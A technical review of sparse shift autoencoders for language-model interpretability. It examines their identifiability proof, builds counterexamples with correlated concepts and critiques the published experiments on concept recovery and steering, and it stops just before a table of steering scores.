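The central argument in the SSAE proof comes from *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022), which considers many prediction tasks that share one learned representation but each depend on only a few factors. For example, one task might depend on colour and size, and another only on shape. If the representation mixes the factors, the tasks need more of its entries, so the representation that lets them use the fewest entries keeps the factors separate. Xu and colleagues reused this argument in 2024 for causal models that are only partly observable. Joshi and colleagues apply it to language models by replacing each task's weights with each pair's concept shift.

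The work on images allowed a picture to be a complicated function of its factors. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that activations are a linear function of concepts. This removes much of the difficulty and lets them work without assuming that concepts are independent or having to know how many concepts change in each pair.

### The four assumptions

Superposition makes it impossible to recover all of c from z by inverting A. But an SSAE only has to recover the varying concepts, which are those that change in at least some of the pairs, because the rest cancel in the differences. Let V be the set of varying concepts, m their number, and A_V the matrix made up of their columns in A. The table lists the assumptions, with the fourth split into its two parts.

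| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | z = Ac | An activation is a sum of concept directions. |
| Distinct directions | A_V s = 0 only if s = 0 | No varying concept's direction is a combination of the others', so m is at most the number of entries in an activation. |
| Full span | the shifts span ℝᵐ | The pairs contain m linearly independent concept shifts. |
| Diversity: separate changes | for every k in V, the sets of changed concepts that leave out k together cover the rest of V | For any two concepts, some pairs change one and not the other, and the reverse. |
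| Diversity: continuous sizes | given which concepts change, their shifts have a probability density | The sizes of the changes vary smoothly and independently enough that they almost never cancel. |

The guarantee allows concepts to be correlated. Sentiment and politeness can change together in most pairs, as long as each sometimes changes without the other. The guarantee also allows two concepts whose directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9, although noise would make them hard to separate in practice.

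### Why sparsity picks out the true directions

The proof has two stages. Without any limit on sparsity, the first three assumptions are enough to show that every autoencoder with m latents and the lowest possible reconstruction error has

D = A_V L,  ŝ = L⁻¹s

for some invertible matrix L. (Here s contains only the varying concepts.) The reason is that the true directions reconstruct every difference vector perfectly, so any other optimal solution must do so too. Since the shifts span all m dimensions, D must then span the same space as the true directions. But L can be any mixture, which is too weak a guarantee for steering.

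The full theorem adds the diversity assumption and sets β to the true average number of changed concepts per pair. Joshi and colleagues prove that L can then only reorder and rescale the concepts, because any other L makes the average number of nonzero latents exceed β.

Each latent is a weighted sum of concept shifts. If the sizes of these shifts vary continuously, they almost never cancel exactly, so a latent that combines sentiment and language is nonzero whenever either changes. Because L is invertible, we can match each latent with a different concept that it includes. Each latent is then nonzero at least as often as its matched concept changes, so the total number of nonzero latents can't fall below the true number of concept changes.

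The total can equal the true count only if every latent is zero whenever its own concept stays the same. A mixed latent can't meet this condition. For example, if the sentiment latent also includes language, it is nonzero in pairs that change language but not sentiment, and such pairs exist by the assumption of separate changes.

Suppose 40% of pairs change only sentiment, 40% change only language and 20% change both. Each concept changes in 60% of the pairs, so the true directions use an average of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 latents per pair. A sentiment latent combined with a "sentiment plus language" latent uses 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, and two mixed latents use 2. Only the true directions satisfy a limit of β = 1.2.

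Despite the method's name, the theorem allows m − 1 of the m concepts to change in every pair, as Joshi and colleagues point out. With three concepts and two changes per pair, the true directions use two latents on average, and any mixture of them uses more.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, exactly m latents, the correct β, the best possible solution and sparsity measured by the count ‖ŝ‖₀. Training uses ‖ŝ‖₁ instead, which the theorem does not cover. The proof also treats the encoder and decoder as matrices and ignores the constants b and e, which can matter for curated pairs. If every pair went from English to French by exactly the same amount, b alone could reconstruct all the difference vectors, and every latent could stay at zero. PCA has the same problem when the texts are always in the same order. The assumption of continuous sizes rules this case out for SSAEs.

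### Random pairs and the number of concepts

Joshi and colleagues write in an appendix that their assumptions cover uniformly random pairs, without filtering out unsuitable ones. Whether this is correct depends first on the collection of texts. If researchers generate sentences from a template that varies only voice, tense and sentiment, random pairs can differ only in those three concepts. In a broad collection such as Wikipedia, almost any concept differs between at least two texts, so V contains nearly every concept the model represents.

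The assumption of distinct directions then fails, because activations with 2,000 entries can have at most 2,000 linearly independent directions. Shi and colleagues describe the same limitation in another linear identifiability theorem, which requires as many latents as activation entries, which excludes superposition. Subtraction therefore does not avoid superposition when the pairs are drawn at random from a broad collection.

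An affine encoder cannot separate more concepts than the activations have entries, so this is more than a gap in the proof. Suppose activations have two entries and three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A difference vector of (1, 1) could mean that the third concept changed or that the first two did. The sparsest explanation is that only the third changed. An affine encoder can't reproduce that answer, because if its third latent does not respond to (1, 0) or to (0, 1), it can't respond to their sum either.

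*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much this matters at a realistic scale. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, a method that searches for the sparsest explanation of each activation needs activations with about 920 entries. A linear readout needs about 20,000, even with some error allowed. Many models have activations with around 4,096 entries, which is enough for the search but far too few for the linear readout. The 920 and 20,000 are order-of-magnitude estimates, because they come from scaling formulas with the unknown constants set to one.

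Random pairs raise these requirements further because the difference between two lists with k nonzero entries each can have up to 2k nonzero entries, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues note in another context. If each text has 100 active concepts, a random pair can differ in up to 200 concepts. The same formulas then give about 1,700 entries for the search and 64,000 for the linear readout.

Subtraction makes the data sparser only for common concepts. If a yes/no concept is present in a fraction p of texts, it differs in a fraction 2p(1 − p) of random pairs, which is smaller than p only when p is above one half. A concept present in 90% of texts, such as being in English, differs in 18% of pairs, but one present in 1% of texts, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge, differs in 1.98%, almost twice as often as it occurs. Most concepts that SAE researchers look for are rare, so random pairing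 makes them harder to find.

### Graded and yes/no concepts

Random pairs can also violate the diversity assumption, which requires concepts to change separately, even in a collection where few concepts vary. Suppose every concept is graded, like sentiment on a continuous scale. Two independent texts almost never match exactly on any concept, so almost every pair changes all of them at once.

If every concept is either present or absent, as being in French is, many random pairs leave a given concept unchanged. But the concept's shift can only be −1, 0 or 1, so the assumption that shift sizes are continuous fails. Joshi and colleagues list distributions with finitely many values among those that don't qualify, using an illustration from Lachapelle and colleagues.

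A third kind of concept, absent from many texts and present to varying degrees in the rest, meets both parts of the assumption. Hotels might be such a concept if a model represents how much of a text is about them. The concept doesn't change between two texts that don't mention hotels, and otherwise its shift can have any size.

Even then, for any two concepts, some texts must contain each one without the other. If every text about the Eiffel Tower is also about Paris, and both concepts are graded, no random pair changes the Eiffel Tower concept while leaving Paris exactly the same. The autoencoder could then add any multiple of the Eiffel Tower shift to its Paris latent without raising the count, and keep the reconstruction correct by subtracting the same multiple of the Paris direction from the Eiffel Tower column. Steering with that column would also change how much the text was about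 Paris.

Yes/no concepts are less of a problem when only one concept changes in each pair. A single nonzero shift has no other shift to cancel it, so the counting argument works whether or not the shift's size is fixed. Ahuja and colleagues' result for pushes of one coordinate also allows fixed sizes. The difficulty arises when several yes/no concepts change at once, as they usually do in random pairs.

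### Two yes/no concepts in random pairs

A small example shows that the theorem's conclusion can be false for random pairs. The example is calculated from the definitions above and is not a published result. Suppose 45% of the texts in a collection are both formal and polite, 45% are neither, 5% are only formal and 5% are only polite. The share of texts with exactly one of the two properties is therefore q = 0.1.

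Let s₁ be the shift in formality and s₂ the shift in politeness. The true latents are s₁ and s₂, and an alternative is to use s₁ and s₁ − s₂. The table lists the possible shifts between a random pair of inputs and the number of nonzero latents each scheme uses. It treats a shift and its opposite as one case.

| Shift (s₁, s₂) | Share of pairs | True latents | Mixed latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 41% | 0 | 0 |
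| (1, 1) or (−1, −1) | 40.5% | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 0) or (−1, 0) | 9% | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) or (0, −1) | 9% | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1) or (−1, 1) | 0.5% | 2 | 2 |
| Average | | 1 | 0.685 |

The mixed latents are sparser because formality and politeness usually change together, and s₁ − s₂ is zero when they do. If β equals the true average of 1, both schemes reconstruct the data perfectly and satisfy the limit, so they score equally on the training objective. If a researcher tightened the limit to 0.8, only the mixed scheme would satisfy it.

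Every other assumption holds here, since only two concepts vary, each sometimes changes alone, and their directions can be distinct. Joshi and colleagues mention that a weaker, more technical condition could replace their fourth assumption. That condition couldn't cover this case, because the guarantee's conclusion is false here.

The harm shows up in the decoder. If the directions of the two concepts are a₁ and a₂, then

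x = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ = s₁(a₁ + a₂) − (s₁ − s₂)a₂

so the column of D for the latent s₁ is a₁ + a₂. The latent itself tracks formality perfectly, but steering with its column changes politeness by the same amount. A researcher who checked only the latents could easily miss this. The latent s₁ has a correlation of 1 with the shift in formality and 0.8 with the shift in politeness. Under Mueller and colleagues' rule, in which two concepts can share a latent, the MCC would be 0.90. The one-to-one matching of Joshi and colleagues gives 0.66, because the latent s₁ − s₂ has a correlation of only 0.32 in absolute value with either concept.

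For other values of q, the average number of nonzero latents in the mixed scheme is

½ + 2q − 1.5q²

compared with 1 for the true scheme. The mixed scheme is sparser whenever q is below 1/3. The correlation between the two concepts is 1 − 2q, so this is the same as a correlation above 1/3. If the concepts usually exclude each other, with q above 2/3, the sum s₁ + s₂ takes the place of the difference.

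In any collection of pairs with two yes/no concepts, random or not, the latents s₁ and s₁ − s₂ are sparser than the true ones when more pairs change both concepts in the same direction than change formality alone. In the example, 40.5% of pairs change both in the same direction and 9% change formality alone. A researcher could correct the problem by adding enough pairs that change only one of the concepts, but that requires knowing the concepts and choosing the pairs, which random pairing was supposed to avoid.

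This problem also occurs on single activations, where the latents c₁ and c₁ − c₂ would be nonzero 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 times per text on average, compared with 1 for the true concepts. Random pairs narrow the range of failures somewhat, because on single activations an autoencoder that allows negative latents has a sparser mixed solution whenever q is below 1/2.

If the changes varied continuously in size, the theorem would apply again. When both concepts changed, s₁ − s₂ would almost never be exactly zero, so it would be nonzero in all the pairs with any change, which are 59% of the total. The mixed scheme would then use 0.5 + 0.59 = 1.09 latents per pair, more than the true scheme. Even tiny variations in size would be enough, because any nonzero latent counts, however small.

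Such tiny variations might make little difference in actual training, because it limits the sum of absolute values. If a₁ and a₂ have length one and are at right angles, a₁ + a₂ has length √2, and rescaling it to length one multiplies its latent by √2. The average sum is then 0.707 + 0.19 = 0.897 for the mixed scheme and 1 for the true one. Slight variations in the sizes would hardly change these figures, so the mixed solution would still count as sparser by this measure, as it does whenever q is below about 0.16.

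### Identifiable autoencoders without pairs

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) describes a structure shared by the guarantees for SSAEs and their rivals. If two sets of concepts explain the same activations, some transformation turns one set into the other. That transformation must satisfy the assumptions about how the concepts are distributed and how they combine into activations. Concepts are identifiable if only harmless transformations, such as reordering, satisfy both sets of assumptions. In the SSAE theorem, linearity allows any invertible matrix, and sparsity then leaves only reordering and rescaling. For independent, normally distributed concepts of equal variance, every rotation satisfies both sets of assumptions, so no amount of data would identify the concepts.

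Joshi and colleagues argue for using pairs partly because the classical theory of sparse coding requires concept directions to be nearly at right angles. They doubt that language models meet this requirement, because concepts such as truthfulness and harmlessness are correlated. However, correlation alone doesn't rule out the classical theory, since concepts that often occur together can still have very different directions. Several papers from 2026 build on the classical theory and use single activations instead of pairs.

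One approach replaces the SAE's encoder with sparse coding, which solves a small optimisation problem for each activation to find the few directions that best reconstruct it. An ordinary encoder computes the latents in a single pass with fixed weights. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that sparse coding recovered synthetic concepts almost perfectly when it used the true directions, even in combinations absent from the training data. It did not close the gap when it used directions that an SAE had learned, because many of them were wrong. The main difficulty is therefore learning the directions rather than computing the latents.

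In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) used sparse coding throughout training so that better latents could lead to better directions. Their method, ConSDL, also corrects the latents for shrinkage caused by the sparsity penalty and discourages directions that are active together from becoming too similar. They tested it on synthetic activations with 768 entries and between 3,072 and 12,288 concepts, of which about 60 were active at a time. In the largest case with equally common concepts, the directions from a standard TopK SAE had an average cosine similarity of 0.18 to the true ones. ConSDL recovered both the directions and the latents almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including those where some concepts were much rarer than others.

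The true concepts in real activations are unknown, so Choi and colleagues measured how well different training runs agreed. Across four vision and language settings, agreement was higher than the average of six SAE methods, by 17.6% for directions and 35.9% for latents. In the synthetic tests, agreement between runs correlated strongly with recovery of the true directions (0.90) and latents (0.99). But concepts occurred independently in the basic synthetic data. Where concepts tend to occur together, as in the formality example, runs could agree on a mixture of them.

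Nelson and colleagues prove a theorem about this kind of agreement for their identifiable SAE. They assume that concepts occur in sufficiently varied combinations, and that the directions active in any two observed activations are close to perpendicular to one another. If two runs also reconstruct the activations well, their directions and latents must nearly match, up to order and sign. They encourage the perpendicularity by adding a term to the loss. They also let latents be negative, and one version uses an encoder that refines its output over five steps.

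On synthetic data with independently drawn directions, the version with all these changes raised the overlap between the active latents of two runs from 11% to 99.7%. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the full version's overlap was 37.5%, slightly below the 39.8% of a standard TopK SAE. Allowing negative latents without the other changes gave the highest overlap, 63.1%. The full version had the lowest reconstruction error, so Nelson and colleagues attribute its low overlap to the training process rather than the encoder's capacity.

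| | SSAE | Identifiable SAE | ConSDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | difference vectors | single activations | single activations |
| More concepts than entries | only if few of them vary within pairs | yes | yes |
| Restriction on directions | linearly independent | nearly perpendicular if active together | discourages similar directions that are active together |
| Main result | proof that it recovers the true concepts | proof that two runs nearly agree | near-perfect recovery in synthetic tests |

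The SSAE has the strongest guarantee of the three but allows the least superposition. It is most useful when a researcher can limit what varies, for instance by pairing texts on the same subject. The methods for single activations have a clear advantage on random pairs from a broad collection, because they can represent more concepts than an activation has entries and don't double the number of active concepts.

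None of these results settles what happens with correlated yes/no concepts. The recovery proof in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* also assumes that features are independent. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) derives identifiability results for discrete concepts from how models learn to predict the next token. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) uses observed attributes of each example that change how likely the concepts are, so it is not label-free.

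## The first tests of sparse shift autoencoders

Joshi and colleagues tested SSAEs on pairs that are much more controlled than randomly drawn texts. Four of their datasets are lists of word pairs that differ in gender or language, and four more contain pairs from existing collections of questions and biographies. The SSAE usually recovered the labelled concepts better than ordinary SAEs, but often by a small margin. The paper reports no test on random pairs.

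### Synthetic shifts

The simplest test used no language model. The researchers generated concept shifts by giving a few concepts random values from a uniform distribution and leaving the rest at zero. The sizes of the shifts vary continuously, as the theorem requires. The researchers then multiplied the shifts by a matrix to produce difference vectors.

When up to two of three concepts changed in each pair, the SSAE had an MCC of 0.999. When up to seven of ten changed, it had an MCC of 0.993, compared with 0.769 for an affine baseline. Many concepts can therefore change at once with little effect on the MCC, as the theorem predicts. The test did not include yes/no concepts, which are the difficult case for random pairs.

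### The word lists and the texts

Each word list has roughly 100 to 200 samples.

| Dataset | What changes within a pair | Sample pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English to French | words for household objects |
| Gender | masculine to feminine | king / queen, heir / heiress |
| Gender and language | either or both | brother / sister, Duc / Duchess, Widow / Veuf |
| Two languages | English and French, or English and German | Infirmier / Nurse, Engineer / Ingenieur |

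In the third list, a third of the pairs change only gender, a third only language and a third both, and the SSAE gets no labels to distinguish them. Joshi and colleagues describe the concepts in the fourth list as correlated. Each pair changes only one of them, but both involve switching from English to another language, so their directions probably overlap. The lists are a little untidy; for example, the printed sample of the fourth includes "headmaster / headmistress", which changes gender rather than language.

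The other pairs come from TruthfulQA, from the sycophancy and refusal questions of Panickssery and colleagues, and from Bias in Bios, a collection of biographies labelled with gender and profession.

The researchers took activations from the last layer of two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M, because the theoretical case for linear directions is strongest there. In a separate check on the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, steering was most accurate at the last layer and almost as accurate around layers 13 to 15. Training an SSAE took 5 to 45 minutes on A100 GPUs.

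### Recovering the concepts

The table gives the MCC for each dataset, with Gemma's score first and Pythia's second. The public SAE is GemmaScope for Gemma and a similar release from the research group EleutherAI for Pythia. Joshi and colleagues trained three common types of SAE themselves, and the table shows whichever did best.

| Dataset | SSAE | Public SAE | Best newly trained SAE | Linear probe |
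|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.912, 0.742 | 0.861, 0.732 | 0.847, 0.706 | 0.879, 0.717 |
| Gender | 0.902, 0.731 | 0.854, 0.720 | 0.842, 0.693 | 0.868, 0.706 |
| Gender and language | 0.890, 0.720 | 0.839, 0.709 | 0.827, 0.672 | 0.856, 0.688 |
| Two languages | 0.905, 0.709 | 0.576, 0.697 | 0.554, 0.549 | 0.775, 0.577 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.759, 0.695 | 0.737, 0.623 | 0.728, 0.663 | 0.776, 0.714 |
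| Sycophancy | 0.707, 0.430 | 0.634, 0.493 | 0.601, 0.474 | 1.000, 0.983 |
| Refusal | 0.623, 0.478 | 0.612, 0.415 | 0.612, 0.455 | 0.900, 0.567 |
| Bias in Bios | 0.823, 0.792 | 0.739, 0.752 | 0.777, 0.772 | 0.973, 0.946 |

The SSAE beat every other unsupervised method in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The exception was sycophancy in Pythia, where it came last. Many of the wins are too small to mean much. On Pythia's word lists, the SSAE led the public SAE by only about 0.01, while its own scores varied by 0.04 to 0.07. On Bias in Bios with Gemma, its scores varied by 0.21.

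The largest gain was on the two-language list with Gemma, where the SSAE scored 0.905, GemmaScope 0.576 and the probe 0.775. A latent that separates English from French and German, but not French from German, would explain GemmaScope's score. If half the words are English, a quarter French and a quarter German, such a latent has a correlation of 1/√3, or 0.577, with each of the two concepts. The Pythia probe also scored 0.577, so it may also have merged French and German, though both matches could be coincidences. In Pythia the public SAE did nearly as well as the SSAE on this list, so the large gain does not hold across models.

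Part of the SSAE's advantage may come from the pairs rather than from sparsity. Subtracting "queen" from "king" removes royalty before training starts, whereas an ordinary SAE has to represent royalty as well as gender. The researchers could have separated the two effects by training an ordinary SAE on the same difference vectors or running PCA on them.

The list that varies gender and language is closest to the case the SSAE was designed for, but it also shows how easily the guarantee could fail. In all four of the printed pairs that change both concepts, gender and language move in opposite directions. "Duc / Duchess" goes from masculine to feminine and from French to English, while "Widow / Veuf" does the reverse. If every such pair in the list follows this pattern, a latent for "gender plus language" stays at zero whenever both change. Using that latent together with a gender latent takes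 an average of 4/3 active latents per pair, the same as using the true concepts, so the number of active latents can't be used to tell which solution is right. Training limits the sum of the latents' absolute values instead, and this sum is smaller for the true concepts as long as the angle between their directions is more than 60 degrees (a cosine similarity below 0.5). When the directions are at right angles, the average sum is 1.33 for the true concepts and 1.61 for the mixed solution.

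The SSAE did worst on sycophancy and refusal, although the probes show that the activations encode both. The answer letters may be the cause, because every pair in the original format changes the behaviour and the letter together, which violates the theorem's diversity assumption.

### Doubts about the scores

It is not entirely clear what the MCC compares. Every pair in the printed gender list runs from masculine to feminine, so the concept shift is constant and cannot correlate with anything. The scores must be computed from something else, perhaps labels for the single words. *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts*, an earlier workshop version by Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, used activations from Llama 3.1. Its poster describes the MCC as a comparison between the decoders of two trained models, which measures agreement between runs rather than recovery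 of labelled concepts.

The probes are also an odd baseline, because they are trained on the labels yet score below the SSAE on all eight word-list comparisons. A probe can classify every word correctly and still have a correlation below 1, because its output need not be proportional to the label. Two of the newly trained SAEs have identical scores on TruthfulQA with Gemma, down to the fourth decimal of the spread, which looks like a copying error.

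### Steering towards a target activation

To test steering, Joshi and colleagues held out pairs that differ in one concept and checked how well the matching decoder column turned one activation into the other. The SSAE was generally the most accurate method, and its advantage was clearest on the two lists that vary more than one concept. Small differences in MCC sometimes accompanied large differences in steering accuracy.

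The paper describes this measure in two ways: as the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the true difference vector, and as the similarity between the steered activation and the target activation. The second is much easier to score well on. For example, if the starting activation is (5, 0, 0) and the target is (5, 1, 0), their similarity is 0.98 before steering. Adding the vector (0, 0, 1), which has a similarity of 0 with the true difference vector, lowers it only to 0.96.

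The researchers also tested whether a direction transfers to new words. They learned an English-to-French vector from the lists that mostly name people and occupations, then applied it to household objects. The SSAE's vector transferred well, while the vectors from ordinary SAEs did no better than simple baselines. The change of domain is modest, since both sets consist of single words.

### Choosing a direction with labels

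An SSAE learns its columns without labels, so researchers must identify afterward which concept each one represents. For the one test on generated text, Joshi and colleagues used the gender labels in Bias in Bios to find the column most correlated with gender. They added it to the last token's activation at Gemma's final layer, gave the model openings such as "The CEO of the tech startup announced", and counted gendered words in the continuations.

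They report that the SSAE vector produced mostly female wording by a strength of 1, while GemmaScope's needed a stronger push. The printed outputs include complete results for two openings about chief executives, one about a research scientist and one about a physicist, with three continuations each. Adding up the paper's own classifications gives these totals:

| Strength | Mostly female | Mostly male | Neither |
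|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The vector works, but it may promote particular words more than a general concept of gender. Two continuations begin with "sheathed" and "sheathe", as if the vector had forced the letters "she" and the model had then completed a different word, and both later use "he". At strength 5, two other continuations begin with the Japanese word for "she". An effect on individual words is plausible at the final layer, where the model has almost no computation left before it chooses the next token.

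The dataset may also encourage this. SHIFT is a method for removing an unwanted concept from a classifier. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* found that deleting the gendered words from these biographies was enough to train an unbiased probe on them.

The researchers could also have used the gender labels to compute a mean difference directly, but the paper doesn't list one among its baselines. Without labels, someone would have to read the output from every column. For Gemma, whose activations have 2,304 entries, three continuations from each of 2,304 columns would make 6,912 texts.

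### More latents than concepts

The theorem assumes that the number of latents equals the number of varying concepts, which nobody knows for ordinary text. In their language-model experiments, Joshi and colleagues therefore used as many latents as there are entries in the activation vector. An appendix compares the two choices. The last column repeats the main Gemma results.

| Dataset | Latents equal concepts | More latents | Main Gemma result |
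|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.990 | 0.761 | 0.912 |
| Gender | 0.991 | 0.720 | 0.902 |
| Gender and language | 0.990 | 0.700 | 0.890 |
| Two languages | 0.990 | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.932 | 0.691 | 0.759 |

The main results also used extra latents, so they should resemble the middle column, but they are much higher. The appendix table does not include the model's name. It may come from the earlier Llama experiments or use the other version of the MCC.

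While the MCC fell, steering similarity rose on every dataset. Joshi and colleagues say it is unclear whether the lower MCC reflects more mixing of concepts. Another possibility is that extra latents split a concept, so that one might respond to French kitchen words and another to French furniture words. Each would correlate only moderately with "French", but both columns could point close to the French direction, and each could fit its own words better than a single shared column. Having more columns also makes a close match more likely.

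### From these pairs to random ones

Joshi and colleagues state in a footnote that they evaluated on existing benchmarks with explicit contrast pairs, not on the uniformly sampled pairs they suggest for practical use. In their limitations section, they call the evidence preliminary, do not claim that SSAEs beat SAEs in general, and explain that they left out large benchmarks because their contribution is theoretical.

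Even with the word lists used in these tests, random pairing would produce very different pairs. In the list that varies gender and language, "brother" is paired with "sister" and "Taureau" with "Cow". If the list contained 100 roles, such as sibling, in equal numbers, two words drawn at random would share a role only 1% of the time. A typical pair might be "brother" and "Cow", which differ in species and family role as well as gender. The number of varying concepts would rise from two to however many distinguish the words in the list, and there would be only a few hundred examples to learn them from.

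The experiments support the weaker claim that an SSAE can often find a separate direction for each concept that varies in an unlabelled collection of pairs, if only one or two concepts vary and almost everything else is held fixed. This removes the need to record which concept changed in which pair, but someone still has to build pairs in which little else changes. Mueller and colleagues later trained SSAEs on sentence pairs drawn without that control.

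## A test on uniformly random sentence pairs

Mueller and colleagues trained SSAEs on sentence pairs drawn uniformly at random. Joshi and colleagues had suggested such pairs for practical use but had not tested them. Two of the four SSAE authors, Shruti Joshi and Dhanya Sridhar, also worked on this study. The SSAEs' latents matched the known concepts about as well as those of any other unsupervised method, but steering with a single latent usually changed several concepts at once.

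### Sentences and pairs

The researchers generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules for building sentences by choosing at random among templates and words. They labelled each sentence for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "Unsuccessfully, the malevolent dragon damaged the corrupted land" is labelled active, past, negative and fantasy.

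By default, the concepts are independent and the values of each concept are about equally common. Two random sentences therefore differ in voice half the time, in tense half the time, in sentiment two thirds of the time and in domain three quarters of the time. On average, they differ in 2.4 of the four concepts. Only 15% of pairs differ in exactly one concept, while 83% differ in two or more. The wording usually differs too.

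The grammar varies little besides the four concepts and the choice of words, so these pairs should not have more varying concepts than an activation has entries. But the four concepts are all categorical, so the SSAE theorem's assumption that shift sizes are continuous does not hold.

The researchers used Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, the same models as in the first SSAE tests. For comparison, they trained three kinds of ordinary SAE on the same sentences:

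- ReLU SAEs, which set negative latents to zero and penalise the total size of the rest
- TopK SAEs, with 128 active latents
- SpADE, which computes each latent from the distance between the activation and a learned point

They also tested the public SAEs for both models, an untrained SAE with random weights, the individual entries of the activations, and linear probes.

The SSAEs used activations from the final layer, while the other autoencoders used the middle layer. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that this confounds the comparison. They kept the difference because, in pilot experiments, the other autoencoders tended to do worse at the final layer.

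### Recovering the concepts

To compute the MCC, the researchers turned the 11 concept values into separate yes/no labels, such as "science or not". For each label, they found the latent that correlated most strongly with it on the training data, then measured the correlation between that latent and the label on the test sentences. They averaged the results within each concept and then across the four concepts.

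The probes did best by a wide margin until the correlation between concepts in the training data reached 0.9. Among the autoencoders, the SSAEs were at or near the top. The TopK SAEs also did well but were weaker on positive sentiment. The public SAEs performed about as well as the best autoencoders trained on the generated sentences. The SSAEs beat the public SAEs in Pythia but not in Gemma.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that researchers may not need to curate data for each concept if their dataset is large enough. This does not favor random pairs in particular, because the public SAEs and the TopK SAEs used no pairs at all. The results also give a reason to keep using labels, since someone who already knows which concepts to look for will usually find them more accurately with a probe.

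### Complete correlation between two values

In further runs, Mueller and colleagues made positive sentiment and the science domain occur together more often in the training sentences, with target correlations from 0.1 to 1.0. They kept the two concepts uncorrelated in the test sentences. The MCC of the probes and SpADE held steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then fell. The SSAEs' MCC held steady up to 1.0, which they say the theory predicts.

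The theory does not predict this steady score, so the score needs another explanation. The SSAE theorem requires each concept to change sometimes without the other, but under complete correlation they always change together. Mueller and colleagues write in a footnote that no method can be expected to separate two completely correlated concepts without further assumptions.

One possibility is that the correlation was incomplete. The paper describes making more of the science sentences positive while leaving sentiment evenly distributed in the other domains, which can't produce a correlation of 1.0. If a quarter of the sentences are about science and all of those are positive, a third of the remaining sentences are positive too, and the correlation is only 0.58. Even if nearly all the sentences were about science, the correlation would stay below 0.82. The researchers also write that they aimed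 for the closest match to the target correlation, so the 1.0 condition may have included many positive sentences from other domains. The SSAEs would then have had plenty of examples in which sentiment and domain changed separately.

If the researchers did reach a correlation of 1.0, by also removing the positive sentences from the other domains, the MCC is a weak test of whether the autoencoder separated science from positive sentiment. Science is one of four domains and positive is one of three sentiments, so together they account for 1/16 + 1/12, or about 15%, of the average. The two are unrelated in the test sentences, so a single latent that merged them could have an average correlation with them of at most 0.71. An autoencoder that merged the two and recovered everything else perfectly would still have an MCC of 0.96.

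The researchers also ran the experiment with the past tense correlated with the passive voice. This test is stricter because each concept has only two values, so if all past sentences are passive and all passive sentences are past, all present sentences must be active. Merging the two concepts would lower a perfect MCC to 0.85. Mueller and colleagues describe the results as largely consistent with the first experiment. The probes' scores dropped sharply once the correlation reached 0.9, and the SSAEs and TopK SAEs were again among the best autoencoders trained on the generated sentences. The public SAEs were far better at recovering the past tense, especially in Gemma.

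Some of the steered text suggests that complete correlation does cause mixing. The researchers steered Gemma towards science with a TopK latent and gave it the opening "Once upon a time". The model wrote about a little girl with a rare genetic disorder when the latent came from uncorrelated training data, and about a "brave little girl" with a heart condition when it came from the 1.0 condition. Mueller and colleagues report that latents from the 1.0 condition tended to change more than one concept. The printed examples come from TopK and ReLU SAEs, so they don't show whether the SSAEs had the same problem.

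### Concepts split across latents

The autoencoders' MCCs were far from 1 even without added correlations. To find out why, the researchers trained classifiers to predict each concept from all the latents and recorded how much the classifiers relied on each latent. They then computed disentanglement and completeness scores.

Disentanglement measures whether a latent is useful for predicting only one concept. If pⱼ is the share of the latent's importance that belongs to concept j, then

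disentanglement = 1 + Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

where the base of the logarithm is the number of concepts. With four concepts, a latent that helps to predict only one of them scores 1, a latent that is equally important for two scores 0.5, and a latent that is equally important for all four scores 0.

Completeness applies the same formula to each concept, using the share of that concept's importance that belongs to each latent. A concept that depends on a single latent scores 1. In an autoencoder with 100 latents, a concept that depends equally on 10 of them scores 0.5.

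All the autoencoders scored high on disentanglement and fairly low on completeness. So a typical latent was informative about one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents, a pattern called feature splitting.

The researchers estimated the amount of splitting by training probes that could use only a limited number of latents. Adding more latents generally made little difference beyond about 10, though probes on the ReLU SAEs were still improving at 50. The SSAEs and TopK SAEs gave the best results for any given number of latents.

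Feature splitting helps explain the low MCCs, since the MCC counts only one latent per label. It is also a problem for steering, because researchers commonly steer with a single latent, which may represent only part of the concept.

### Steering one concept at a time

For each of the 11 values, the researchers took the latent with the highest correlation and set it to five times its maximum on the training data. They rebuilt the activation and added back the autoencoder's reconstruction error, so only the change to the latent could affect the result. They then used probes at the final layer to measure how much the log-odds of every value changed.

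Let Sᵢⱼ be the change in value j when they steer with the latent for value i. They define two scores:

selectivity of i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sᵢⱼ|

independence of i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sⱼᵢ|

Selectivity compares a latent's effect on its own value with its total effect on the others. Independence compares the right latent's effect on a value with the total effect of the other latents on it. The sums leave out all values of the target's own concept, since pushing a sentence towards science should make news less likely. Both scores can therefore exceed 1.

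Suppose the science latent raises science by 4, raises active voice by 1, lowers passive voice by 1 and leaves the other values unchanged. Its selectivity is 4 / (1 + 1) = 2. A latent that changed all 11 values by the same amount would score between 0.11 and 0.14, depending on how many values its own concept has.

The table gives the mean scores, with the highest selectivity of any single latent in the last column.

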